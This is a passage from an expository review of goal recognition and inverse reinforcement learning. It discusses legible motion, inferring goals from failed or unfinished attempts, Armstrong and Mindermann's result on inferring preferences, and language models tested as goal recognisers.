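Suppose the waiter walks straight ahead. Each step brings her closer to both tables by the same amount, so the excess cost stays at zero for both, and the probabilities remain at their priors for the first seven of her ten steps. Increasing $\beta$ doesn't help, because it multiplies a difference of zero. The observer can wait, or use other information, such as which guests have ordered soup.

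Sarah Keren, Avigdor Gal and Erez Karpas (2014) proposed measuring this property of an environment by its worst-case distinctiveness, the greatest number of steps an agent can take along an optimal path before an observer can tell which goal it is pursuing. In the dining room, this number is seven. It is a property of the room and the list of goals, so an owner can calculate it before any waiter arrives. The measure is defined for agents that act optimally. An observer who allows for mistakes will never be certain of the goal, but will still learn nothing about it from those seven steps.

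They also looked for ways to redesign an environment so that agents reveal their goals sooner. A row of plants from the tile in front of the counter to the far end of the room would force the waiter to go left or right with her first step. Both tables would still be ten steps away, but the worst-case distinctiveness would fall from seven to zero. The gap in Baker and colleagues' wall had a similar effect, since it gave the alien a shortcut to B, and not taking it was evidence that the alien was going elsewhere.

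Agents can also act in ways that make their goals easier to infer. Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa (2013) distinguished predictable robot motion, which an observer who knows the goal would expect, from legible motion, which lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly. They scored legibility by using essentially the formula above to calculate the probability of the true goal at each moment, then averaging these probabilities with more weight on the early part of the movement.

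If the waiter is going to table A, she can take her three steps to the right first. With equal priors and $\beta = 1$, the probability of A is then 0.88 after one step, 0.98 after two and over 0.99 after three. Her route is still ten steps long. A robot arm that reaches for one of two nearby objects usually has to take a less efficient path to be legible. The efficient path is nearly straight, so the arm has to swing out on the far side of its target, away from the other object.

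Exaggeration helps only up to a point. If the waiter takes a fourth step to the right, she passes table A's column and wastes effort whichever of the two tables she is heading for, so the probability of A doesn't increase. An observer may also start to wonder whether she is going to a third table. In related work the same year, Dragan and Srinivasa limited how far a robot could depart from efficient motion for a similar reason.

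An observer who uses the formula assumes that the waiter is simply trying to reach a table. The observer will therefore underestimate the evidence from an agent who is trying to make their goal legible, and can be badly wrong about one who is trying to mislead, since that agent could take the same three steps to the right before turning left.

### Learning how a particular agent behaves

All the methods so far assume that agents choose low-cost routes, though the costs may be specific to the agent. Excess cost doesn't reflect a habit of taking one of several routes with equal costs. For example, a person in *GRAIL* always walks to the grocery through the park, but setting off due east has zero excess cost for either destination.

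Elhadad and colleagues therefore train a separate policy for each candidate goal on recordings of agents pursuing that goal. To recognise a goal from a new prefix, their program compares each observed action with the one each policy would have taken, and picks the goal whose policy matches most closely on average. This comparison needs no planner. In a test based on the grocery example, with two goals and 20–40% of the path visible, the program identified every goal correctly. A recogniser that had learned efficient routes through Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, did no better than chance.

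The experiments also varied the number of goals on a nine-by-nine grid. The agent took the shortest path in one condition, and in the other it made unnecessary turns on the spot before each action, which slowed it down without changing its path. The table gives F1 scores, which combine how often a recogniser is right when it names a goal with how often it names that goal when it is the true one. A score of 1 means it made no errors. "Cloning" trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's action in each state. "GAIL" trains a policy until a second network cannot reliably distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations.

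| Goals | Path seen | Extra turns: Q-learning | Extra turns: cloning | Extra turns: GAIL | Shortest path: Q-learning | Shortest path: cloning | Shortest path: GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 10% | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
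| 4 | 20% | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 30% | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 20% | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

A third variant, which also learns a reward function, scored slightly below GAIL throughout. With six goals and a tenth of the path observed, no method reached 0.6, even when the agent moved perfectly. Learning from demonstrations helped most when the agent made extra turns and there were more than two goals. The Q-learning recogniser was usually best when the agent took the shortest path and there were two or four goals.

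Small differences in this table mean little. Each score is an average over ten runs, and the scores for Q-learning and cloning often varied by 0.2 or more between runs. There were only ten recordings per goal, seven for training and three for testing. The extra turns are also an unusual kind of imperfection, because under the prefix formula they would add the same amount for every goal and cancel out. A recogniser that measures progress could therefore still identify the goal.

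### Many destinations and a known history

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task, with 24 possible destinations on a simulated pedestrian map. Each simulated walker had lasting preferences and might wrongly believe that some places were closed. The model estimates these preferences and beliefs from a walker's earlier trips, then combines them with the current path to predict the destination. The table shows how often the top choice was correct for this model and for one given only the current path. Random guessing would be right 4% of the time.

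| Path seen | Preferences, beliefs and path | Path only |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.9% | 6.1% |
| 20% | 20.5% | 11.0% |
| 30% | 24.1% | 16.5% |
| 40% | 31.7% | 23.5% |
| 50% | 36.3% | 28.0% |
| 60% | 40.6% | 30.2% |
| 70% | 45.5% | 36.4% |
| 80% | 53.0% | 45.1% |
| 90% | 58.5% | 51.5% |
| 100% | 55.6% | 44.4% |

Given the first tenth of the path, the fuller model was only slightly more accurate than always guessing the walker's most frequent destination, which was right 12.3% of the time. For walkers who were not in the training data, the model was less accurate than that guess (11.7% against 15.4%). At this stage, nearly all the useful information is in the prior.

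The model's accuracy fell over the last 10% of the path, even though that part includes the destination. Doering and colleagues explain that the model averages over all the steps, which reduces the influence of the final one, and that it receives no signal that the walk has ended. A person would see the walker stop at a café and sit down, but the model receives only the café's location, which the walker might be passing through.

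They also tested inverse planning, with a prior based on each walker's past visits. Its accuracy at the halfway point was 34.8%, slightly below their model's, but it rose to 67.7% after 90% of the path and 93.1% at the end. The simulation favoured inverse planning because the walkers followed nearly shortest paths, as the method assumes. The gap would probably be smaller with real pedestrians.

Percentages of the path are useful for comparing methods, but an observer can't calculate them while the agent is still moving. To know that she has seen 30% of a path, she would have to know where it ends, which means already knowing the goal. If the agent fails or gives up, there may never be a completed path to measure. A recogniser in use therefore has to calculate its confidence from only the steps observed so far.

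### Language models as recognisers

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people do and why, so they might recognise goals without special training. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on standard planning problems, including stacking blocks and delivering packages. Each model received the rules, the starting state, a list of candidate goals (14.5 on average) and some of the agent's actions. It had to give every goal a probability and then explain its answer.

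The researchers compared these recognisers with a method that counts landmarks, which are actions any plan for a given goal must include. If a goal has ten landmarks and the agent has carried out four, the goal scores 0.4, and the method picks the goal with the highest score. The table shows how often each recogniser ranked the true goal first, alone or tied.

| Recogniser | 10% of actions | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
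|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 45% | 59% | 69% | 87% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 69% | 77% | 86% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 37% | 45% | 55% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 32% | 36% | 38% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 7% | 7% | 21% | 25% |

These figures are not comparable with those for the other recognisers, because the observed actions are a random sample from the whole plan, kept in order, so a 10% sample might include the last action. A recogniser that names several tied goals is also scored as correct if the true goal is among them. With 10% of the actions observed, GPT-OSS-20B named 4.9 goals on average and the landmark method named 1.3. If the credit is divided among the goals named, GPT-OSS-20B scores 28% and the landmark method 39%, which reverses their order.

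GPT-4o was no more accurate with the complete plan than with a tenth of it, so it apparently relied on which goal seemed plausible from the outset and made little use of the evidence. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time of the experiments, made more use of the evidence but still performed much worse than the landmark method. Qwen often returned no answer, so its scores partly reflect a failure to follow the required format.

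Some of the clearest errors came from problems with only one observed action. After an agent put down block D, GPT-4o wrote that none of the candidate goals mentioned D, when several did, and rated them all equally. After an agent stacked block O on block R, GPT-4o wrote that this favoured goals with O on R, but again rated all the goals equally. After an agent picked up block P, GPT-4o favoured goals that involved P, but the true goal did not prominently involve it. People often move things just to get at something else, so a recogniser that favours goals involving the objects an agent has touched will often make this mistake, whereas a planner would work out what moving P makes possible.

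After seeing only one action, the models could also be too confident. When an agent picked up block O, GPT-4o settled on a single goal and happened to choose the right one, although several others suited the action equally well. GPT-OSS-20B handled another single action better. After an agent stacked D on E, the model worked out the resulting state, counted how many facts of each goal were now true, and chose correctly.

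But counting facts treats the current state as if it were the final one. On another problem, GPT-OSS-20B was shown 10% of the actions and chose a goal because all four of its facts were true, when the agent was only passing through that state. GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake when shown a complete plan. It recognised that one goal had already been achieved, but chose a taller tower because it assumed the agent was still building. The prompt did not tell the models how much of the plan they were seeing, or that there might be gaps. The true goal can depend on this information, so the failures are at least partly due to the task rather than the models.

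The explanations are also imperfect evidence of how the models reached their answers. The prompt asked for the probabilities before the reasoning, so a model may have justified an answer it had produced in some other way. Gusmão and colleagues suggest that asking for the reasoning first might improve the results, but they did not test this.

### What the list of goals assumes

Every recogniser described here chooses from a fixed list of goals. This assumes that the true goal is on the list and that the agent has only one listed goal at a time. It also assumes that someone has described the goals at the right level, since "open the door" and "serve lunch" can both describe the same steps. Baker and colleagues' participants had a list too, because the three goals were marked on the screen.

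The formula cannot reject every goal on the list, because it makes their probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the waiter turns round at the counter, walks five steps directly away from both tables and then takes one step towards table A's side of the room. She is probably going somewhere that isn't on the list, such as the cellar. Reaching A would now take 10 more steps in total than going there directly from the counter, and reaching B would take 12 more. The difference is still 2, so with equal priors and $\beta = 1$ the probability of A is 0.88, the same as when she was walking straight towards it.

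One remedy is to add a candidate for "something else", such as an agent that wanders at random and takes each of the four directions with probability ¼. It would produce any particular six steps with probability 1/4,096, while the formula gives about 1/22,000 for A and 1/163,000 for B. If all three candidates start out equally likely, the wanderer now has a probability of 0.83. The total cost matters again because it no longer cancels. The observer learns that neither table explains the walk well, but not where the waiter is going.

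Elhadad and colleagues describe recognising goals outside the list as an open problem. To solve it, a recogniser would have to detect that a goal is new or generate candidate goals as it runs. Their method also needs demonstrations of each goal before it can recognise that goal. Doering and colleagues likewise leave the discovery of new goals to future work. Meltzoff's 18-month-olds were not given a list of goals, but they completed the acts they had seen fail.

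## How can a failed attempt be told from success at something else?

Any failure to reach one goal is also a success at producing whatever happened instead. When the adult in Meltzoff's experiment pulled at the dumbbell and his hands slipped off, he failed to pull it apart, but he did exactly what someone who wanted to slide his hands off it would do. If an observer may consider any goal, the actions will always have achieved one of them perfectly. To conclude that the adult tried and failed, the observer has to believe that few people would have that other goal, and that someone who wanted to pull the dumbbell apart could plausibly fail in this way.

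### Three slips of the hand

Suppose an observer starts with a probability of 0.3 that the adult wants to pull the toy apart and 0.01 that he wants to slide his hands off it (all the numbers in this example are made up). An honest attempt ends in a slip with probability 0.2, and a deliberate slide looks like this with probability 0.9. After one slip, the odds in favour of a failed attempt are

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.01 \times 0.9} \approx 6.7$$

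The adult then does the same thing twice more. If each slip is an independent accident, each one multiplies the odds that he was trying to pull the toy apart by 0.2/0.9. The odds fall to 1.5 after the second slip and 0.33 after the third, so the observer should now think it three times as likely that he meant to slide his hands off. Meltzoff's infants also saw three slips, yet most of them pulled the toy apart.

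But slips with the same toy are rarely independent. Suppose instead that the toy is stiff with probability 0.2, that everyone's hands slip off a stiff toy, and that nobody's hands slip off a loose one. The probability of a first slip is still 0.2, but the second and third are then certain. The odds after three slips are

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.01 \times 0.9^3} \approx 8.2$$

Two observers can therefore agree about the adult's likely goals and how often people slip, yet reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about why attempts fail. An observer who is unsure can combine the two explanations. Even if she gives the stiff-toy explanation only a one in ten chance, the odds after three slips are 1.1, because three independent accidents in a row are so unlikely.

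The calculation also leaves out the adult's persistence. Someone who wanted to slide his hands off the toy would have succeeded the first time and had little reason to do it again. If he would repeat it with probability 0.2 each time, while someone still trying to pull the toy apart would continue with probability 0.8, the two repetitions multiply the odds of a failed attempt by 16. Even with independent slips, the odds become 5.3 to 1 in favour of a failed attempt. This argument is weaker for actions that people enjoy repeating, such as bouncing a ball.

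### A planner that can fail

A poor plan can also cause a whole series of mistakes. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used this idea in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, which introduced the Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) method. They demonstrated it in the maze game with locked doors, using three gems and single-use keys.

SIPS assumes that the agent searches for a plan but gives up after considering a limited, random number of states. The search favours states that are easy to reach and seem close to the goal, though it sometimes picks others. When the search ends, the agent follows the path to the last state it picked, even if that state is well short of the goal. It searches again when it reaches the end of the path, or sooner if something unexpected happens. Its estimate of distance ignores locked doors, so it may use its only key on the door nearest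 the gem without noticing a second door behind it.

The observer's program starts with a set of hypotheses, called particles, each of which combines a goal drawn from the prior with a simulated agent pursuing it. At each step of the real agent, the program does the following:

1. It moves every simulated agent one step, searching for more of a plan only if the current one has run out.
2. It multiplies each particle's weight by how well the simulated state matches the observed one.
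3. It takes the share of the total weight on each goal as that goal's probability.
4. If a few particles hold most of the weight, it copies the heavy ones and drops the light ones.

In an optional fifth step, called rejuvenation, the program proposes new goals near the agent's current position, or a new plan from around the point where the old one stopped matching. This lets it recover a goal it dropped too early.

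In one run, the agent uses its key on the first door to the blue gem and can go no further. SIPS settles on the blue gem as the goal. Bayesian IRL, which assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent, ranks the red gem first and stops updating once the agent can't reach any goal. A recogniser adapted from Ramírez and Geffner's planning method gives all three gems equal probability. In another failed run, where only the yellow gem is still within reach, this recogniser treats the failure as progress towards the yellow gem and wrongly infers that it was the agent's goal.

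Agents that turn back cause a similar problem. Suppose an agent wants the blue gem but walks four steps past the key it needs, towards the yellow gem, before turning round. Under the prefix formula, each step past the key wastes two units of effort if the goal is blue, because the agent will have to come back, and none if it is yellow. When the agent turns, the wasted effort is 8 units for blue and 0 for yellow. Each step back then adds 2 units for yellow and none for blue. With $\beta = 1$ and equal priors on these two goals, the probability of blue is only 0.02 after two steps back, and it doesn't reach 0.5 until the agent is at the key again.

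The formula counts four mistakes, but the agent made only one, forgetting the key. As with the stiff toy, one cause explains several bad outcomes. If we give such an oversight a probability of 0.1 and still treat any steps away from the yellow gem as random errors, the probability of blue is 0.43 after one step back and 0.85 after two.

### Tests of the planning model

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared these methods with people's judgments in a pilot study with eight participants (the supplement says five). The participants watched ten runs in the maze, six of which included a failure or a clearly inefficient route, and judged the goal every six steps. Their average judgments correlated at 0.89 with SIPS and 0.51 with Bayesian IRL, even though the researchers let Bayesian IRL use the observed runs in advance to work out the value of each state. On one run where the agent turned back, the correlations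 were 0.99 and 0.80. The study was very small, and the researchers designed the runs to show inefficiency or failure, so we can't infer from these figures how the methods would compare on ordinary behaviour.

The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first for simulated agents that planned imperfectly. The block task was to spell one of five words by stacking lettered blocks, and the network task was to carry out one of 20 sets of attacks on computer servers.

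| Task | Path seen | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL given the runs in advance | Planning method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, 3 goals | 50% | 50% | 42% | 46% | 100% |
| Taxi, 3 goals | 75% | 67% | 92% | 79% | 100% |
| Maze, 3 goals | 50% | 75% | 33% | 55% | 70% |
| Maze, 3 goals | 75% | 70% | 33% | 75% | 83% |
| Blocks, 5 goals | 50% | 90% | 47% | 77% | 100% |
| Blocks, 5 goals | 75% | 97% | 53% | 93% | 100% |
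| Network, 20 goals | 50% | 80% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Network, 20 goals | 75% | 80% | 5% | 100% | 100% |

The planning method usually did best, although it needed up to 30 times as much computation per step as SIPS. It could also rank the true goal first while giving it a low probability. Halfway through the taxi runs, it gave the true goal an average probability of 0.35, compared with 0.33 for guessing. Bayesian IRL did badly on the larger tasks mainly because it couldn't finish calculating the value of each state, so its scores there are weak evidence about whether Boltzmann-rationality is a good assumption.

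These results are also weak evidence about failed attempts, because most of the tasks don't allow an agent to fail irreversibly. The researchers also left out rejuvenation, which they consider necessary for highly inefficient and failed plans. And they generated the runs with the same planning model that SIPS assumes. To check whether SIPS depended on this, they recorded people doing two of the tasks. With three quarters of each run visible, SIPS ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% with blocks. But they recorded a run only after the person had reached the goal, so this test apparently included no failures.

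### Mistaken goals, actions and beliefs

Arwa Alanqary and colleagues extended the model in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* to cover mistakes other than planning errors. The agent can also confuse its goal with a similar one, or carry out an action it hadn't planned. In their example, someone leaves the house without their keys. If the person turns back after one step, an observer might attribute the mistake to a stray action, but if they get to the bus stop first, they more likely forgot to plan for the keys.

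In the block task, one agent wants to spell "pear" but stacks "paer". People who watched this favoured "pear" as soon as all four letters were stacked, and stayed confident as the agent corrected the order. A Boltzmann-rational model rated "reap" as more likely, because "paer" takes fewer steps to turn into "reap" than into "pear". The model compared the words only by the number of steps needed to reach them, whereas people seem to have asked which word the agent might have misspelled.

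The analysis used judgments from 18 people in the maze experiment and 27 in the block experiment. Each experiment had 16 runs. The full model's correlation with the average judgments was 0.87 for the mazes and 0.86 for the blocks, the highest of the models tested. However, models with only random action errors did slightly better on the maze runs that contained only such errors. The Boltzmann-rational model also matched people well on the block runs with poor plans, probably because the agent had to undo only one or two moves. A detailed model of mistakes seems to help most when a mistake lasts for several steps.

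Alanqary and colleagues also asked participants whether a mistake had occurred. When one had, 81% noticed it in the maze task and 70% in the block task, but in the block task people correctly identified the mistaken actions only 20% of the time. An observer can therefore infer the goal correctly without being able to explain what went wrong.

Sometimes the plan is good but the agent is wrong about how the world works. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) treat such an agent's actions as nearly optimal in the world it believes in. Their program first estimates what a person expects each action to do, using the person's behaviour on tasks with known goals. It then uses this estimate to infer the person's intentions on new tasks. One training task is not enough, because whatever the person did could be explained by a belief that those actions led straight to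 the target. The researchers therefore used several tasks, and in some experiments also assumed that the person's beliefs were close to the truth.

Twelve people tested the method by playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players often crashed and seemed to underestimate gravity. Their actions made more sense in a slower version of the game, so the program assumed they expected the craft to move more slowly than it did. It then worked out where each player expected to go next and fired the thruster that would best take the craft there. Players landed significantly more often with this help. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

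A crash in this game therefore need not mean that the player wanted to crash, or even that they chose badly given what they believed. But the result is only indirect evidence of those beliefs. The help also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might have made the game easier whatever the players believed. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check the estimated beliefs directly, since nobody knows the players' true beliefs.

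### Demonstrations labelled as failures

If someone has already marked a demonstration as a failure, a program can learn from it in a different way. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, gave their program one set of successful demonstrations and one set of failed ones. It looks for a policy that resembles the successes and differs from the failures, as measured by how often each feature of the reward function occurs. For each feature, the failed demonstrations contribute a weight

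$$w^F = \frac{\text{average under the current policy} - \text{average in the failures}}{\lambda}$$

which the program adds to the weight from the successes. For example, suppose a robot's current policy takes it close to a person twice per trip on average, while the failed trips did so five times. With $\lambda = 10$, this feature gets a weight of (2 − 5)/10 = −0.3 from the failures, so the robot learns to keep away from people. If a feature is as common under the current policy as in the failures, its weight from the failures is zero. The program starts with a large $\lambda$, so that it mostly ignores the failures, and gradually reduces it.

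This design deals with an ambiguity in the failure label, which covers both trips that were wrong from start to finish and trips that were wrong in only one respect. In tests that included simulated and real robot navigation, the method learned faster and generalised better than a standard IRL method that used only the successes, especially when successes were few.

However, the method can't tell a failed attempt from success at something else, because whoever labels a trip as a failure must already know what the robot was supposed to do. Shiarlis and colleagues suggest having people fail on purpose in a simulator. Someone who deliberately drives a simulated robot into a pedestrian has done what they meant to do, but the method treats the trip the same as an accident. The infants in Meltzoff's study had the harder task of working out the goal from failures alone, and they treated the failures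 as evidence of what to do rather than what to avoid.

Grollman and Billard (2011) came closer to the infants' task with a method that learns from failed attempts at a movement. But *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) points out that someone had to label those attempts as failures and sort them by hand into those that overshot the goal and those that fell short. It adds that methods that handle unlabelled bad demonstrations need most of the demonstrations to come from experts. An observer who sees one stranger fail at an unfamiliar task has neither labels nor expert demonstrations.

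In *Learning Goals from Failure* (2021), Dave Epstein and Carl Vondrick trained a model on videos of accidents to represent what people had been trying to do, without direct labels for those goals. Their work also drew on the research with infants.

More recent methods mostly use failures for other purposes. *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification* (Wu and Cao, 2025) rewards an agent for behaving differently from its past failures, which helps when the task seldom gives a reward. *Learning from Failures* (2025) builds failures into IRL to reconstruct the rewards that language models learn from human feedback. Both methods are meant to improve or explain a learning system rather than to work out what someone who failed was trying to do.

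### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Every method so far assumes something about how agents fail. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that observers need such assumptions. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. A pair fits the person if $p(R) = \pi$, where $\pi$ is the person's actual policy. They suppose that the observer knows $\pi$ perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise.

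Even then, every reward function fits, because we can pair any $R$ with a planner that ignores $R$ and always produces $\pi$. Watching the adult with more toys would therefore not help. In this respect the problem is worse than the usual ambiguity of IRL, much of which an observer can remove by watching a rational agent in enough different environments.

A natural response is to choose the simplest pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Any pair that fits contains enough information to work out the policy, so its program can't be much shorter than one for the policy alone. Three contrived pairs come close to this minimum:

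- The planner always produces $\pi$, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The planner takes whichever action earns most at once, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner takes whichever action earns least at once, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

Under the second pair, the adult wanted his hands to slip each time and has never made a mistake. This applies the "success at something else" reading to everything he does, and a preference for simplicity doesn't rule it out.

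We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If a planner and a reward function fit someone's behaviour, we can fit it equally well by reversing the sign of the rewards and using a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever rewards it receives. An adult who wants the toy apart and is fairly good at getting what he wants can then be described as wanting it in one piece and being equally good at getting what he doesn't want. The second description is longer only by the instructions for the two reversals.

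All of these pairs predict the same behaviour, so an observer can predict what the adult will do next without choosing between them. Helping him does require a choice, because he may want the toy pulled apart or left alone. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on an earlier result to show that, whatever policy the helper follows, under some reward function it loses at least half the most that any policy could lose under any reward function. Without further assumptions, the helper can't rule out that the person has that reward function.

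The argument about simplicity is less conclusive than the proof that every reward function fits. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation of a person is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the contrived ones. They argue that human biases take a lot of detail to describe, that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple rule that separates preferences from mistakes. Even if the conjecture is false, the sensible explanation and its opposite are still about equally simple.

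Still, people judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. The priors of 0.3 and 0.01 in the example of the slipping hands are such assumptions, as is the possibility of a stiff toy. An observer could estimate such priors by watching other people, but only if she assumed that those people were usually doing what they wanted.

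One reply to the theorem is therefore to state the assumptions openly and test whether they give sensible results. SIPS assumes that agents search only briefly for efficient routes to their goals. Reddy and colleagues give their program the goals of the training tasks so that it can estimate people's beliefs separately. In a simulation, a method that tried to learn the rewards and the beliefs together did much worse, as one would expect from the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann also see promise in starting with a planner that makes only random errors and adjusting it to fit a person's systematic ones. If any such assumption is wrong, the observer may be confident of the wrong goal.

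Another reply is to look for other kinds of evidence, such as what the person says. However, speech is also behaviour, so it is already part of $\pi$. A contrived pair can reward the adult for saying "Whoops" just as it rewards him for slipping. The word is evidence of a failed attempt only if we assume that people usually say it about results they didn't want. People's considered reports about their own values are also imperfect evidence, since their answers can change with the order of the questions.

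An observer might instead examine how the person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob is betting as though he has that pair. She calls his bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that she will lose. The two motives give her exactly opposite rewards but lead to the same action. If we could read the program she follows, we could see whether it estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when those chances are good, or estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are poor.

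Reading the program helps only if we know what its parts represent. A variable named "probability of winning" might track something else. If Alice were human, her brain activity would have no labels at all, so the observer would first have to work out which activity represents her chance of winning.

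## How should reward inference treat a trajectory that stops early?

To learn a reward function from a trajectory that stops early, an observer needs an assumption about why it stopped. Suppose a film shows a waiter leaving the kitchen and walking along a corridor of five cells, numbered from the kitchen, and ends when she reaches cell 3. If the film ended because she had arrived, cell 3 was her destination, but if the tape ran out, she may have been heading for cell 5.

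### The probability of stopping

The likelihood should therefore include the stop as well as the actions. Let $\pi_R(a \mid s)$ be the probability that an agent with reward function $R$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $h_R(s)$ be the probability that the record stops in state $s$. The probability of a prefix that stops at step $t$ is then proportional to

$$\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi_R(a_i \mid s_i)\,[1-h_R(s_i)] \;\times\; h_R(s_t)$$

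The likelihood of a trajectory under a reward function is the product of the probabilities of each action, of the record continuing after each earlier state, and of the record stopping where it did. We can leave out the transition probabilities because they are the same for every reward function.

If a time limit or a camera ends the record, $h$ doesn't depend on $R$, so it cancels when we compare reward functions and only the actions matter. $h$ may still depend on the state. For example, if a pillar blocks the camera's view after cell 3, the record ends there for everyone, wherever they are going. But if the agent ends the record by arriving or giving up, $h$ depends on what she wants, so the stop is evidence about her goal.

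Suppose a walker is equally likely to be going to cell 3, 4 or 5, and would take the same first three steps, to cell 3, in each case. If the film runs until she stops walking, and she stops with probability 0.9 at her destination and 0.05 in any other cell, the probability that she was going to cell 3 is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05), or 0.9. If the film was set to last exactly three steps, that probability stays at one third. An observer who finds these two explanations for the film's ending equally plausible should average their likelihoods for each destination, which gives a probability of 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.525 + 0.525), or about 0.48, for cell 3.

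The choice of which recordings to keep can matter in the same way. If the restaurant saves only films of trays that reached their table, the end of a saved film shows where the waiter was going.

### Treating the last cell as the destination

*In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Zhu, 2024) describes what goes wrong when a program runs standard IRL on an unfinished trajectory. The program compares the expert's steps so far with an equally long path from its own current policy, and raises the reward for whatever appears more often in the expert's path. Because it ignores anything that could come after those steps, it treats the latest step as the final one.

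In the corridor, suppose each cell has its own reward, initially zero, and the waiter may also stand still. Her prefix visits cells 1, 2 and 3. To match it, the program has to raise cell 3's reward enough that its policy walks straight there. Neither her prefix nor the policy's three-step path reaches cells 4 and 5, so their rewards stay at zero. The learned policy then walks to cell 3 and stays there. This would be correct if people stopped only at their destinations and the film always ran until they stopped.

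Robots that copy unfinished demonstrations can make the same mistake. In *Learning Forward & Reverse Skills from a Single Unfinished Demonstration* (2026), a robot learned four tasks, including opening a lock, from demonstrations that stopped before the task was complete. A standard method that reproduces the recorded movement stopped where the demonstration did and completed the task in 2 of 20 attempts, while the new method succeeded in 18. The new method modelled the movement as turning around an axis while sliding along it, continued that motion, and used force readings to regulate its progress.

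That method assumes the rest of the task continues as it began. This is reasonable for a half-turned lock, but it would not have helped with Meltzoff's toys, where repeating the failed attempts would not achieve the goal.

### Learning while the agent is still moving

Liu and Zhu's alternative updates a reward function after every step of a single ongoing trajectory. Unlike goal recognition, it doesn't need a list of candidate goals. The loss for step $t$ is

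$$L_t(\theta) = -\gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \frac{\lambda\gamma^t}{2}\,\lVert\theta - \bar\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the parameters of the reward function, such as its feature weights, and $\pi_\theta$ is a Boltzmann-rational policy for that reward function. The first term is small if the reward function makes the observed action likely. The second penalizes moving away from $\bar\theta$, a starting guess from earlier experience, with strength $\lambda$.

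After each new step, the program does the following:

1. It improves its policy once for the current reward function.
2. It uses this policy to generate a complete path from the expert's starting state.
3. It generates a second path from the expert's latest state and action, and joins it to the observed prefix.
4. It adjusts the reward function to favour the joined path over its own path from the start, and moves $\theta$ towards $\bar\theta$.

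If all rewards in the corridor start at zero, the program's first policy moves at random. It reaches cells 4 and 5 sooner when it starts from cell 3 than when it starts from the kitchen, so these cells also gain reward, which they don't when the program compares only prefixes.

Suppose instead that the program's current estimate of the waiter's goal is cell 1. Over six steps, the program's own path is 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. The joined path is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 1, because the policy sends the waiter back towards cell 1 as soon as it takes over. If we ignore discounting, the joined path has three fewer visits to cell 1, two more to cell 2 and one more to cell 3. The program therefore lowers the reward of cell 1 and raises the other two.

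### Is it circular to fill in the ending?

If actions have predictable effects, the ending that the program adds to a trajectory follows from the likelihood of the observed prefix alone, even though the program seems to generate that ending without evidence and then learn from it.

For this kind of policy, $\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = Q_\theta(s,a) - V_\theta(s)$, where $V_\theta$ is the value of a state, including a bonus for keeping the policy random, and $Q_\theta(s,a) = r_\theta(s,a) + \gamma V_\theta(s')$. To see how the likelihood changes with $\theta$, we take the gradient, written $\nabla$. With the weights $\gamma^i$ from the loss, the prefix contributes

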